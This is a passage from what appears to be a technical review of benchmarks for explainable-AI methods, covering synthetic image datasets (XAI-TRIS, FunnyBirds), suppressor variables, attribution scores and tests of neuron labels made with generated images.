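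The backgrounds are white noise (every pixel is independent), smoothed noise (neighbouring pixels are similar) and photographs from ImageNet. This makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images. The researchers trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each, plus a linear model for the linear rule. They compared 16 heatmap methods with four null baselines: two edge detectors (Sobel and Laplace), a random map and the image itself.

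They tried 20 signal strengths, but only to choose one for each dataset at which the networks were at least 80% accurate. They scored the heatmaps only at that strength, so the results show how accuracy changes with signal strength, but not how the heatmap scores change.

| Rule | α, white noise | α, smoothed noise | α, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
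| XOR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.60 |

No method was best throughout. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the clearest drop was in the mass score under the rigid rule. But the signal strength under that rule also fell from 0.575 to 0.375, which made the shape fainter, so the smoother background may not explain the whole drop. Only the XOR rule has the same strength for both kinds of noise and allows a clean comparison. Clark and colleagues say that an alternative would have been to fix the strength across all datasets, and they advise caution about the rigid results because the shapes in those images stand out so strongly.

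The null baselines did well. On smoothed noise, one of them, the Laplace edge detector, beat nearly all 16 methods under the rigid and XOR rules. It did so despite a disadvantage in the scoring. An edge detector marks the outline of a shape, and in the researchers' check of the EMD score, an outline did worse than a map of only part of the shape.

On smoothed noise under the rigid rule, heatmaps scored much better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, although the two were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%). LIME produced almost nothing meaningful on these images but did better on an earlier version that was only 8×8 pixels, so its failure may have more to do with the number of pixels than with the rules.

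### A pixel without information that still gets weight

The researchers attribute the lower scores on smoothed noise to suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical relationship with the label, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that has one. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case with two features, which can be translated into pixels. Suppose pixel 1 brightens by 1 if an object is present and by another 1 if there is stray light. Pixel 2 shows only the stray light, which occurs independently of the object.

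| Object (label) | Stray light | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, pixel 2 alone gives 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Pixel 1 alone gives 75%, because a value of 1 is ambiguous. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 gives 100%. The best linear model therefore has weights of 1 and −1, and a heatmap based on the size of the weights marks both pixels equally.

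A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative feature. In the version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the informative feature and the suppressor both contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the ratio of the best weights is w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂. If c = 0.8 and s₁ is four times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 3.2 times the informative feature's in magnitude. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients and several other common methods assign importance to the suppressor.

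Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that an explanation should not mark pixel 2. They want a feature to count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a requirement that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed. Their reason is how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue marked on a heatmap may reject a model that was only using that tissue to correct for noise, and a scientist may mistake the marked tissue for a new sign of disease. In photographs, suppressors could include lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the thing to be recognised.

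The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Haufe and colleagues cite a formal version, the sensitivity axiom. If an input differs from the reference input in only one feature and the prediction differs too, that feature must get some importance. Changing pixel 2 alone changes the output, so a map that gives pixel 2 no importance breaks the axiom. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but not as definitions of a correct explanation.

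The disagreement is largely about which intervention to consider. Switching on the stray light brightens both pixels and leaves the output the same, so a sweep over lighting would correctly find that lighting has no effect on this model. Editing only pixel 2 does change the output, so pixel 2 matters to the model even though lighting doesn't.

A faithful pixel map has to include pixel 2, since the model cannot compute its answer without it. The XAI-TRIS scores on smoothed noise therefore measure whether a reader can safely take the marked pixels as evidence about the label. A low score doesn't show that a heatmap misdescribes the network. The networks probably did use the background, which is easy to estimate from neighbouring pixels and subtract when it is smooth. Under the linear rule, the linear model was 89.7% accurate on white noise and 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the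 shape was fainter in the smoothed noise.

Deletion tests reward the opposite result. In the two-pixel example, the model's mean squared error is 0. Setting pixel 1 to zero raises it to 1.5, and setting pixel 2 to zero raises it to 0.5. A deletion test would therefore penalise a map that treated pixel 2 as irrelevant, while a benchmark that follows Haufe and colleagues would penalise a map that marked it. A method can't do well on both, so a paper that reports either score should say what that score measures.

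Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, designed a method called PatternLocal to leave suppressors out. It starts with a simple linear model fitted around one image, as in LIME. It then looks at similar training images and computes, for each pixel value xⱼ,

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ),

where ŷ is the linear model's output. (The full version adds a term for stability.) In the two-pixel example this gives 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, because the stray light is unrelated to the output.

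Gjølbye and colleagues also plotted EMD and mass scores against signal strength on white and smoothed noise, curves that the original benchmark lacked. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods under the XOR and rigid rules, except on smoothed noise under the rigid rule, where edge detectors did as well or better. The researchers attribute this to the sharp outlines of the tetrominoes. The edge detectors failed in their brain MRI examples, where the artificial lesions lack clear edges. So this null baseline does well partly because the benchmark's shapes are sharp, and the earlier result does not mean that edge detectors would beat heatmaps on most images.

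The curves show each method at its best, because the researchers tuned its settings at every signal strength by comparing its maps with the true regions. A user with ordinary photographs has no true regions to tune on. The researchers also trained a separate network for each strength, so the slope cannot be attributed to the heatmap methods alone. PatternLocal compares the same position across many images, which makes sense for brain scans taken from a standard angle but much less sense for holiday photographs.

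### Small shapes on "Where's Waldo?" pages

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to test the scores themselves. It focuses mainly on class activation maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM. The images were made by drawing circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on pages from the crowded "Where's Waldo?" picture books. The shapes varied randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and many were very small, which made them difficult for coarse maps to capture. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

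The researchers compared each map with the true region by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both:

cosine = (sum of sᵢ over R) / (√(sum of sᵢ² over all pixels) × √k)

In the 4 by 4 example, the cosine similarity is 8/(6 × 2) = 0.67. A uniform map scores the square root of the region's share of the image, so this baseline also varies with the size of the shape. It is 0.5 in the example and 0.1 for a shape that covers 1% of the image. The study reports averages, but a curve of cosine similarity against shape size would have suited a dataset designed to include tiny shapes.

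Its main question is which scores computed without a true region agree with cosine similarity. One popular score, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with 0.5 at nearly every pixel did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, and it also did well on ADCC, a composite score meant to prevent this. On the generated shapes, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with cosine similarity of all the scores tested.

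This supports the case for null baselines in Clark and colleagues' work and extends it from heatmap methods to the scores that rank them. It also suggests that damaging an image can be a poor test or a reasonable one, depending on how it is done. A score called ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. It fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding pixels. ROAD gave low scores to all the trivial maps and agreed much better with the true regions than Average Drop did. Zhang and colleagues had also found some agreement between deletion and the answer key in their hand-built network.

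ROAD uses only the order of the pixels by importance. Raising every value in one map to the power 1/8 spread the importance over much more of the image but left ROAD at 0.71. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore combine ROAD with two other measures, one of which penalises maps that mark a large area, into a score called ARCC. The same change lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC agreed best with the true regions on the generated shapes, but a penalty for large maps is bound to help when many of the true regions are small. On FunnyBirds, whose scores come from removing parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

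The study also proposes RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from several layers to get a sharper one. On photographs, RefineCAM raised ARCC in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network. Part of the gain may come from a smaller area penalty, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to concentrate a map on fewer pixels.

Domeniconi and colleagues call marking the background "definitely an error" because the background does not predict the class. The two-pixel example shows that it is not necessarily an error. A network may still compare a shape with its surroundings to find the edge, especially when the shape has a random colour and the page is full of other drawings. As with CLEVR-XAI, high accuracy cannot rule this out, but a test that changed only the pixels around each shape could.

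## Removing one part at a time: FunnyBirds and scores based on interventions

A renderer can change one thing in a scene and leave the rest alone, so it can also supply the correct answer that an explanation has to match. Suppose a network gives a rendered bird a score of 12 for its class. Without the beak, the same bird scores 7, and without the tail it scores 11. The beak is then worth 5 and the tail 1. In general, if f(x) is the network's score for an image and x∖j is the same image without part j, the true importance of that part is

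gⱼ = f(x) − f(x∖j).

If the network ignores beaks, the beak's importance is zero, so the *OpenXAI* objection doesn't apply.

Hesse and colleagues built the FunnyBirds dataset around this idea. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which combine into 2,592 possible birds. They chose 50 of these at random as classes, then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly. With all five parts removed, classification was no better than guessing, so the background does not reveal the class.

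An image of a bird without a beak would normally fall outside the training distribution. FunnyBirds avoids this by removing between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. When the remaining parts fit several classes, all of those classes count as equally correct during training.

Explanations come in different forms, so the benchmark converts each one into an importance score for every part, a list of important parts, or both. For a heatmap, a part's score is the total importance of its pixels, and the list contains every part whose score exceeds a set share of the heatmap's total. LIME, as used here, only marks regions as important or not, so it gives a list but no scores.

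### Completeness, correctness and contrastivity

Completeness asks whether the list P covers what the network used. The preservation check removes every part that is not on the list and counts how often the network's answer c stays the same. The deletion check removes the parts that are on the list and counts how often the answer changes:

preservation = (1/N) Σ [c(x with only P) = c(x)]

deletion = (1/N) Σ [c(x without P) ≠ c(x)]

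The sums run over N images, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A further check finds the sets of parts that are enough to identify the class, then measures how much of the best-matching set appears in the explanation.

An explanation can score higher on all three checks by listing more parts. A score called distractibility therefore measures the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves out. A part or object is unimportant if removing it lowers the network's score by less than 5%. Completeness is the average of distractibility and the mean of the three checks. An explanation that lists everything has a completeness of about 0.5, as does one that lists nothing.

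A method that only located the bird would do much better. It would list all five parts and no background, passing the preservation check every time and the deletion check nearly every time. It would lose points only for listing parts the network ignores. High completeness is therefore weak evidence that an explanation identifies which parts matter.

Correctness is more demanding. The single-deletion score compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the ranking by true importance:

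single deletion = 1/2 + (average of ρ) / 2

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation for one image. With n parts and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a part's two ranks.

| Part | Fall in score when removed | True rank | Rank in explanation A | Rank in explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wings | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
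| Feet | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Explanation A swaps the top two parts, so Σd² is 2, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the score is 0.95. Explanation B swaps the bottom two and gets the same score, even though those parts hardly matter and A is wrong about which part matters most.

A random ranking has an average ρ of 0, which gives an average score of 0.5, so a score of 0.6 means an average correlation of only 0.2. A uniform heatmap might beat 0.5, because summing its pixels within each part ranks the parts by size, and larger parts may well matter more to the network. The published comparison doesn't include this null baseline.

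Contrastivity measures whether an explanation changes appropriately with the class whose score it explains. The benchmark picks two other classes that each share two parts with the bird, say the beak and tail with one class and the wings and feet with the other. The explanation of the first class's score should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation of the second class's score does, and the wings and feet less. The target-sensitivity score is the share of these comparisons that match this expectation, so a random map scores about 0.5. The test uses only images where removing the parts shows that the network treats the two classes differently.

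### Twenty-four combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. They ran six general methods on three standard networks, and two more methods only on the transformer. The other four combinations each used a different model designed to be easier to explain. The highest average over the three properties was 0.90, for BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

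Correctness was weak throughout, with no combination scoring above 0.79, while the best completeness score was 0.97 and the best contrastivity score was 0.99. The table gives the correctness of four general methods. RISE repeatedly covers random areas of the image and credits the pixels that are visible when the model's score is high. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel value by its gradient.

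| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A different method comes first on each network, and on ResNet-50 all four are close to the score of a random ranking. The average over the three properties also changes with the network. Grad-CAM averages 0.86 on VGG16, the best of the general methods there, but only 0.66 on the transformer. A researcher who tested on one network could easily recommend the wrong method for another.

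Hesse and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low correctness. The methods may find the important areas but be bad at weighing them against each other, or a heatmap may be too simple to describe the network.

Newer methods haven't solved the problem. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six methods on the same three kinds of network. Their method had the best completeness on all three, up to 0.97. Correctness ranged from 0.44 to 0.78, and another method beat theirs on every network. *ConEx* (2026) also uses the benchmark, as a check that avoids the off-distribution images of pixel deletion, and *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies its ideas to customisable medical images to test correctness and contrastivity.

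### A network that came last because of a bug

ProtoPNet, one of the four models designed to be explained, matches patches of the image to patches of training images, called prototypes, that they supposedly resemble. Hesse and colleagues rendered the images, so they knew where every part was and could check these matches automatically. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same part as their prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, too many to show which one the network was using.

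FunnyBirds includes a similar check on counterfactual visual explanations, which swap pieces of a network's internal features between two images until the network's answer changes. Even when two birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair did not involve the same part in both images.

ProtoPNet's published correctness score was 0.24, by far the lowest. This corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, which should have been a warning sign, because it means the explanation ranked the parts in roughly reverse order. The researchers attributed the low score partly to poor localisation, but an explanation that pointed to the wrong places at random would score about 0.5.

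The cause was an error in the benchmark's code, which Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) describe in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Correcting it raised the correctness score to 0.75. The benchmark had also represented each patch as a filled rectangle, although ProtoPNet computes a finer map of where the image resembles the prototype. With these maps, correctness rose to 0.83, above every other combination in the original comparison. Contrastivity rose from 0.46 to 0.56 with the corrected code and to 0.64 with the finer maps.

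The correction does not cover the check on the 1,000 patches. The two findings are compatible, since ProtoPNet may rank the parts well while presenting matches that make no sense to a person. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) later applied the scores to more networks of this type and reported problems with both correctness and contrastivity, so ProtoPNet's corrected result may not hold for all such networks.

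### When either of two parts is enough

The main objection to removing one part at a time is that one part can substitute for another. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) uses clip-art pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. Suppose a network has learned this rule and a picture contains both. Removing either one doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there. Single removals therefore give both an importance of zero, although they are the only things the network uses.

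Removing both together reveals the mistake. The table compares this network with one that needs both the sun and the dog, and with one that gives half a point for each. All three score 1 on the full picture and 0 with both removed.

| Network's rule | Fall without the sun | Fall without the dog | Fall without both | Excess of the joint fall over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun or dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
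| Sun and dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Half a point each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column measures the interaction. A positive value means the parts can replace each other, a negative value means they need each other, and zero means they work separately. Removing one part at a time gives the correct total only in the last row.

Hesse and colleagues anticipated the general objection, arguing that the only perfect account of a network is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand, so every explanation has to simplify. They simplify by imagining a model that handles each part separately, and they acknowledge that the real network may not work this way. They think it is too early to test explanations of how features combine, since most explanations give one number per feature.

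This is a reasonable defence of using one number per part, but it doesn't settle which number is correct. The Shapley value, which Zhou and colleagues used for their altered photographs, also gives one number per part, by averaging what the part adds over every order in which the parts could appear. In the picture with the sun and the dog, it gives each of them 0.5 under all three rules. Both parts therefore get credit in the "or" case, although the values don't distinguish the three rules. An explanation that followed the Shapley value would lose points on the single-deletion score because it divides credit differently, even if it described the network correctly.

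Redundancy is also common in FunnyBirds. Each class has 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in only one part (3 other beaks, 2 other pairs of eyes, and so on). If the 49 other classes are drawn at random from the remaining 2,591 combinations, the chance that none of them is a neighbour is about 67%. So for roughly two thirds of the classes, any four of the five parts are enough to identify the bird.

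The training images with missing parts make this worse. When four parts are enough to identify the class, the network is trained to give the same answer as with all five. Its raw score can still drop when a part is removed, but the order of these drops may partly reflect chance in training. This would be a third reason for the low correctness, and the flaw would be in the order used to judge the explanations, not in the explanations themselves. It might also help explain BagNet's good result, since a network that adds up evidence from separate patches comes closer to the assumption behind removing one part at a time.

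The dataset could support a better test. Each bird has five parts, so rendering every combination of present and missing parts takes only 2⁵ = 32 images per bird. The networks were trained on birds with several parts missing, so these images would resemble their training data. The results would show which parts can replace each other and would give exact Shapley values. A researcher could then check whether an explanation with low correctness was wrong about the network or only divided the credit among the parts differently.

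*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) computed exact Shapley values for parts of objects in photographs and compared them with the effects of removing parts in a different way. The Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.43 with those effects, compared with 0.48 for scores from covering one part at a time. But the reference ranking also came from removing parts, so the comparison favoured the simpler method and provides little evidence about which method handles redundancy better.

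### Rendering a part away or painting over it

Lei You also reran the single-deletion test for RISE on the three standard networks and got within 0.005 of each published score, so the scores are reproducible when the code is right. However, the true importance of a part depends on how the part is removed. In another test, software either filled in the part's area from the surrounding pixels or covered it with background texture. The ranking of parts from the rendered removals had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the rankings from these edits.

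Part of this disagreement probably arises because the edited images look less like the training images than properly rendered birds do, which is a good reason to trust the renderer more. Near-ties between redundant parts could also contribute, since small changes in the score would reorder them. Either way, a correctness score depends on how parts are removed, just as a deletion score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

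### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026) extended the approach to other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, which left 47 classes because some birds had differed only in colour. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from a fixed centre, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. For tabular data, they used three numerical features, and an intervention lowered one of them by a small step.

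The silhouette classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89, and the time-series classifier only 0.63 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms). The researchers argue that low accuracy doesn't matter here because the true importances describe whatever the model does, right or wrong. This is an advantage over answer keys such as the one for CLEVR-XAI, which need an accurate model.

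They compared each heatmap with the true importances using three scores. Similarity scales both maps to add up to 1, takes the smaller value at each pixel and adds these values up, so 1 is perfect. The AUC is close to the one in the lesion study, with 0.5 for a random map. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the heatmap's distribution is from the true one, and lower is better. These are the averages for silhouettes:

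| Method | Similarity | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME comes last on similarity and first on the other two scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the regions in LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from the background. This gives them a high AUC without showing which part of the bird matters. They conclude that all the methods perform poorly, and the low similarity scores seem to support this.

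The similarity scores are hard to interpret, though. For the three gradient methods, the average is 0.38 and the standard deviation across images is about 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Most images must therefore score near 0 or near 1, and few score near the average. It would be more useful to know what the images in each group have in common.

The answer key also gives every pixel in a part the part's full importance. Suppose removing either a 100-pixel beak or a 1,000-pixel wing lowers the score by 2. The true map puts ten times as much total importance on the wing as on the beak. A heatmap that correctly divided the total equally between the two parts would have a similarity of only 0.59. The original FunnyBirds score avoids this problem by adding up the importance within each part before comparing.

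Silhouettes cause a further problem for parts that lie inside the outline. An eye inside a white head is invisible, so the network can't be using it. But the intervention sets the eye's pixels to black, which leaves a black hole in the head, and any change in the score then measures the network's reaction to that hole.

On time series, RISE had the best similarity (0.522) and KernelSHAP by far the worst (0.007). On tables, the plain gradient was nearly perfect at 0.980, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.642. The researchers suggest that tables are easier because they are less complex, but this doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. Each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is the change in the model's output when it drops by one step. For such a small step, that change is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. Integrated Gradients, as used here,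 measures the change from a reference point where every feature is 0. If the intervention had set features to 0, the gradient would probably have lost its advantage.

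## Testing explanations given in words: neuron labels and models' own accounts

Researchers can compare a heatmap with a region of an image, but they can't do this with a label such as "this neuron responds to polka dots". They can instead test the prediction it implies, that pictures of polka dots will activate the neuron more than other pictures. Cammarata and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind by writing a program to draw curves. Writing a new program for every label in a large network is impractical, but image models that draw from a written prompt can produce most of the test images.

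### Drawing the label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use the label itself as the prompt. The image model Stable Diffusion XL draws 50 pictures of, say, polka dots. The researchers run the network on these drawings and on a control set of ordinary photographs, average the neuron's activation over each image, and compare the two groups of numbers. The first score is the AUC, here the chance that a random drawing activates the neuron more than a random control. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD):

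MAD = (mean for drawings − mean for controls) / (standard deviation of controls)

Suppose the activations are 3, 4 and 6 for three drawings and 0, 1, 2 and 5 for four controls. The drawing has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 drawing-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The means are 4.33 and 2, and the controls have a standard deviation of 2.16, so the MAD is 1.08. A label unrelated to the neuron should get an AUC of about 0.5 and a MAD of about 0.

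Kopf and colleagues checked this on output neurons, whose correct label is the name of a class. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The generated images activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class. This is an easy test, though, because a random label is usually very different from the correct one, and "coffee mug" is much easier to tell from "submarine" than from "teacup".

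They then compared three labelling methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. MILAN, which writes free descriptions with a captioning model, had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65, so many of its labels were no better than chance. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.78 to 0.95. It picks labels from a long word list using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. INVERT, which picks the dataset label whose images the neuron best separates from the rest, scored 0.73 to 0.96. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose labels, and CLIP-Dissect usually had the higher MAD. Scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers.

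### When the drawing is at fault

MILAN's labels included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". An image model can hardly draw these, so an accurate label may score low because the generated images don't show the concept. If half the images miss the concept and activate the neuron no more than the control images do, even a perfect label gets an AUC of only 0.75.

Kopf and colleagues reply that people should be able to understand an explanation, so a label that is hard to draw is partly at fault. This is a fair point about "similar patterns" but not about "white areas", which anyone can understand and a short program can draw. A drawing program is still the better generator for colours, edges and curves. For other labels, a person or a second model should check that the generated images match the label before anyone decides the label is at fault.

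### "Golden retriever" for a neuron that responds to all dogs

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for any dog and 0 for anything else, and 12% of the control photographs show dogs. If the label being tested is "golden retriever", all its drawings get 10. Counting ties as half a win, the AUC is 0.94 and the MAD is 2.7. The correct label, "dog", gets the same scores because its drawings also all get 10. If 40% of the drawings for the label "animal" show dogs, its AUC is only 0.64 and its MAD is 0.9. The scores are therefore lower for a label that is too broad, but not for one that is too narrow.

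In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that this is a general problem. They took correct labels for a set of inputs, randomly deleted half of the positive ones, and checked whether each score fell noticeably. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons. The two *CoSy* scores fell for only 53% (AUC) and 60% (MAD). When the researchers added false positives instead, both scores fell for over 99%. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

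The problem is hard to avoid with generated images. The test treats every control photograph as a negative example, even if it shows what the label describes. Without a record of which controls contain dogs, the test cannot detect that the label "golden retriever" leaves most of the neuron's activity unexplained.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining drawings with photographs. Precision is the share of images of the labelled thing that activate the neuron, and drawings can measure it. Recall is the share of activating images that show the labelled thing, and people or another model can measure it on real photographs. The F1 score combines them:

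F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The label "golden retriever" has a precision of 1 for the dog neuron. If 5% of the photographs that activate the neuron show golden retrievers, the label's recall is 0.05 and its F1 is 0.10, compared with an F1 of 1 for "dog". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks labels by the share of generated images that strongly activate the neuron. This measures only precision, so "golden retriever" would pass.

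### Near misses

A sweep can also separate these labels if it includes drawings on which they disagree.

| Drawing | "Golden retriever" | "Dog" | "Furry animal" | "Pet on a lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever on a lawn | high | high | high | high |
| Golden retriever on a sofa | high | high | high | low |
| Poodle on a sofa | low | high | high | low |
| Wolf in snow | low | low | high | low |
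| Tortoise on a lawn | low | low | low | high |

A careless prompt might produce only the first kind of drawing, and all four labels predict the same response to it. Images of narrower concepts (several breeds) show whether "dog" is too broad, images of sibling concepts (poodles) show whether "golden retriever" is too narrow, and changes of scene show whether the animal matters at all.

Software can help choose the near misses. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of regions of the human brain, uses a language model to propose concepts related to each target. A vision-language model then checks that each selected image shows the related concept and that the target is absent. The same procedure would work for generated images. Checking that the target is absent matters most, because if the target is a web, an image model asked for a spider may well add one.

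In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) use near misses to write labels rather than to test them. For each photograph that strongly activates a neuron, they find the most similar photograph that activates it less than average. They show both groups to a vision-language model and ask what only the first group contains. One neuron's top photographs nearly all showed spiders, and older methods labelled the neuron "spider" or "garden spider". The photographs that activated it less also showed spiders and insects, but no webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The neuron's fifth-strongest photograph showed a web without a spider, which supports that label.

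The method also removes from a neuron's summary whatever the two groups share. On average, drawings made from its labels activated the neurons 14% more than drawings made from the labels of SemanticLens, the method it extends. But this correction can remove too much. For a neuron that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat, so the method suppressed "animal" and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the correction's strength gave "African elephant".

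### Scoring a label against the rest of the list

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compare a label with every other label in the vocabulary instead of with control photographs. They draw 40 images for each label k and compute the neuron's average response a(k). Then

score = (a(k) − lowest response) / (highest response − lowest response),

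where the lowest and highest are taken over all labels. A score of 1 means that no other label on the list does better. "Golden retriever" and "dog" would still tie for the dog neuron, but the full list of responses would also show a high value for "poodle", so a researcher could see the mistake.

A score of 1 doesn't mean the label is right, because the right one may not be on the list. The null baseline also varies greatly between layers. Random labels from the Broden vocabulary scored 0.09 on average in the last block of a ResNet50 and 0.51 in the first. INVERT scored 0.34 in the last block and 0.60 in the first, but the baseline correction used for heatmaps changes these scores to 0.28 and 0.18, reversing their order. The higher raw score in the first block is therefore not evidence that early neurons are easier to label.

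Dreyer and colleagues attribute the high baseline to a small gap between the lowest and highest responses. A small gap alone cannot raise the score, because the formula divides by it. A random score of 0.5 means that the average label's response is halfway between the lowest and highest, so no label stands out. This fits their other suggestion, that the vocabulary doesn't suit early layers.

The choice of vocabulary can also change which method scores higher. In the same network's last block, INVERT scored higher than SemanticLens on ImageNet class names (0.80 against 0.75) but much lower on a list of object parts and attributes (0.28 against 0.49).

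### Putting the test in a loop

Generated images can also help find better labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the neuron and five chosen at random. A small language model receives the names and their scores and proposes a new label. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it, the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score, and the label joins the list. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and the method selects the label with the highest score.

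For one neuron in a network trained on scenes, the best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66.

"Weightlifting" is a better label than "pool table", but it doesn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron more than dumbbells do. The neuron may respond to two separate things, or to something that both scenes contain. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to pursue the highest-scoring idea and neglect others. Testing images of pool tables without cues, and of long bars outside a gym, would be more informative than testing another synonym for weightlifting.

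For 25% of neurons, the loop found a label better than any on its starting list. The table gives scores averaged over six combinations of network and training data, with 100 neurons in each.

| Source of labels | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with another image model (FLUX) | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting list, without the loop | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
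| Best rival method on each score | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

LINE selects labels whose generated images activate the neuron, and the first two scores are higher for such labels. LINE and *CoSy* both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL, so a label could score well partly because of a quirk in how that model draws it. AUC and MAD dropped with FLUX, which suggests a small effect of this kind, although LINE still outperformed the other methods.

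The last column is a better check because it uses no generated images. It correlates the neuron's activation on real photographs with another model's estimate of how well each photograph matches the label. Zaigrajew and colleagues take LINE's lead on this score as evidence that its success is not an artefact of the generated images. But the loop raised the correlation by only 0.002, and in three of the six settings the starting list did better without it. All the correlations are also tiny. The loop is good at finding labels that pass the test it was tuned on, but there is little evidence that those labels describe the neuron's responses to photographs any better.

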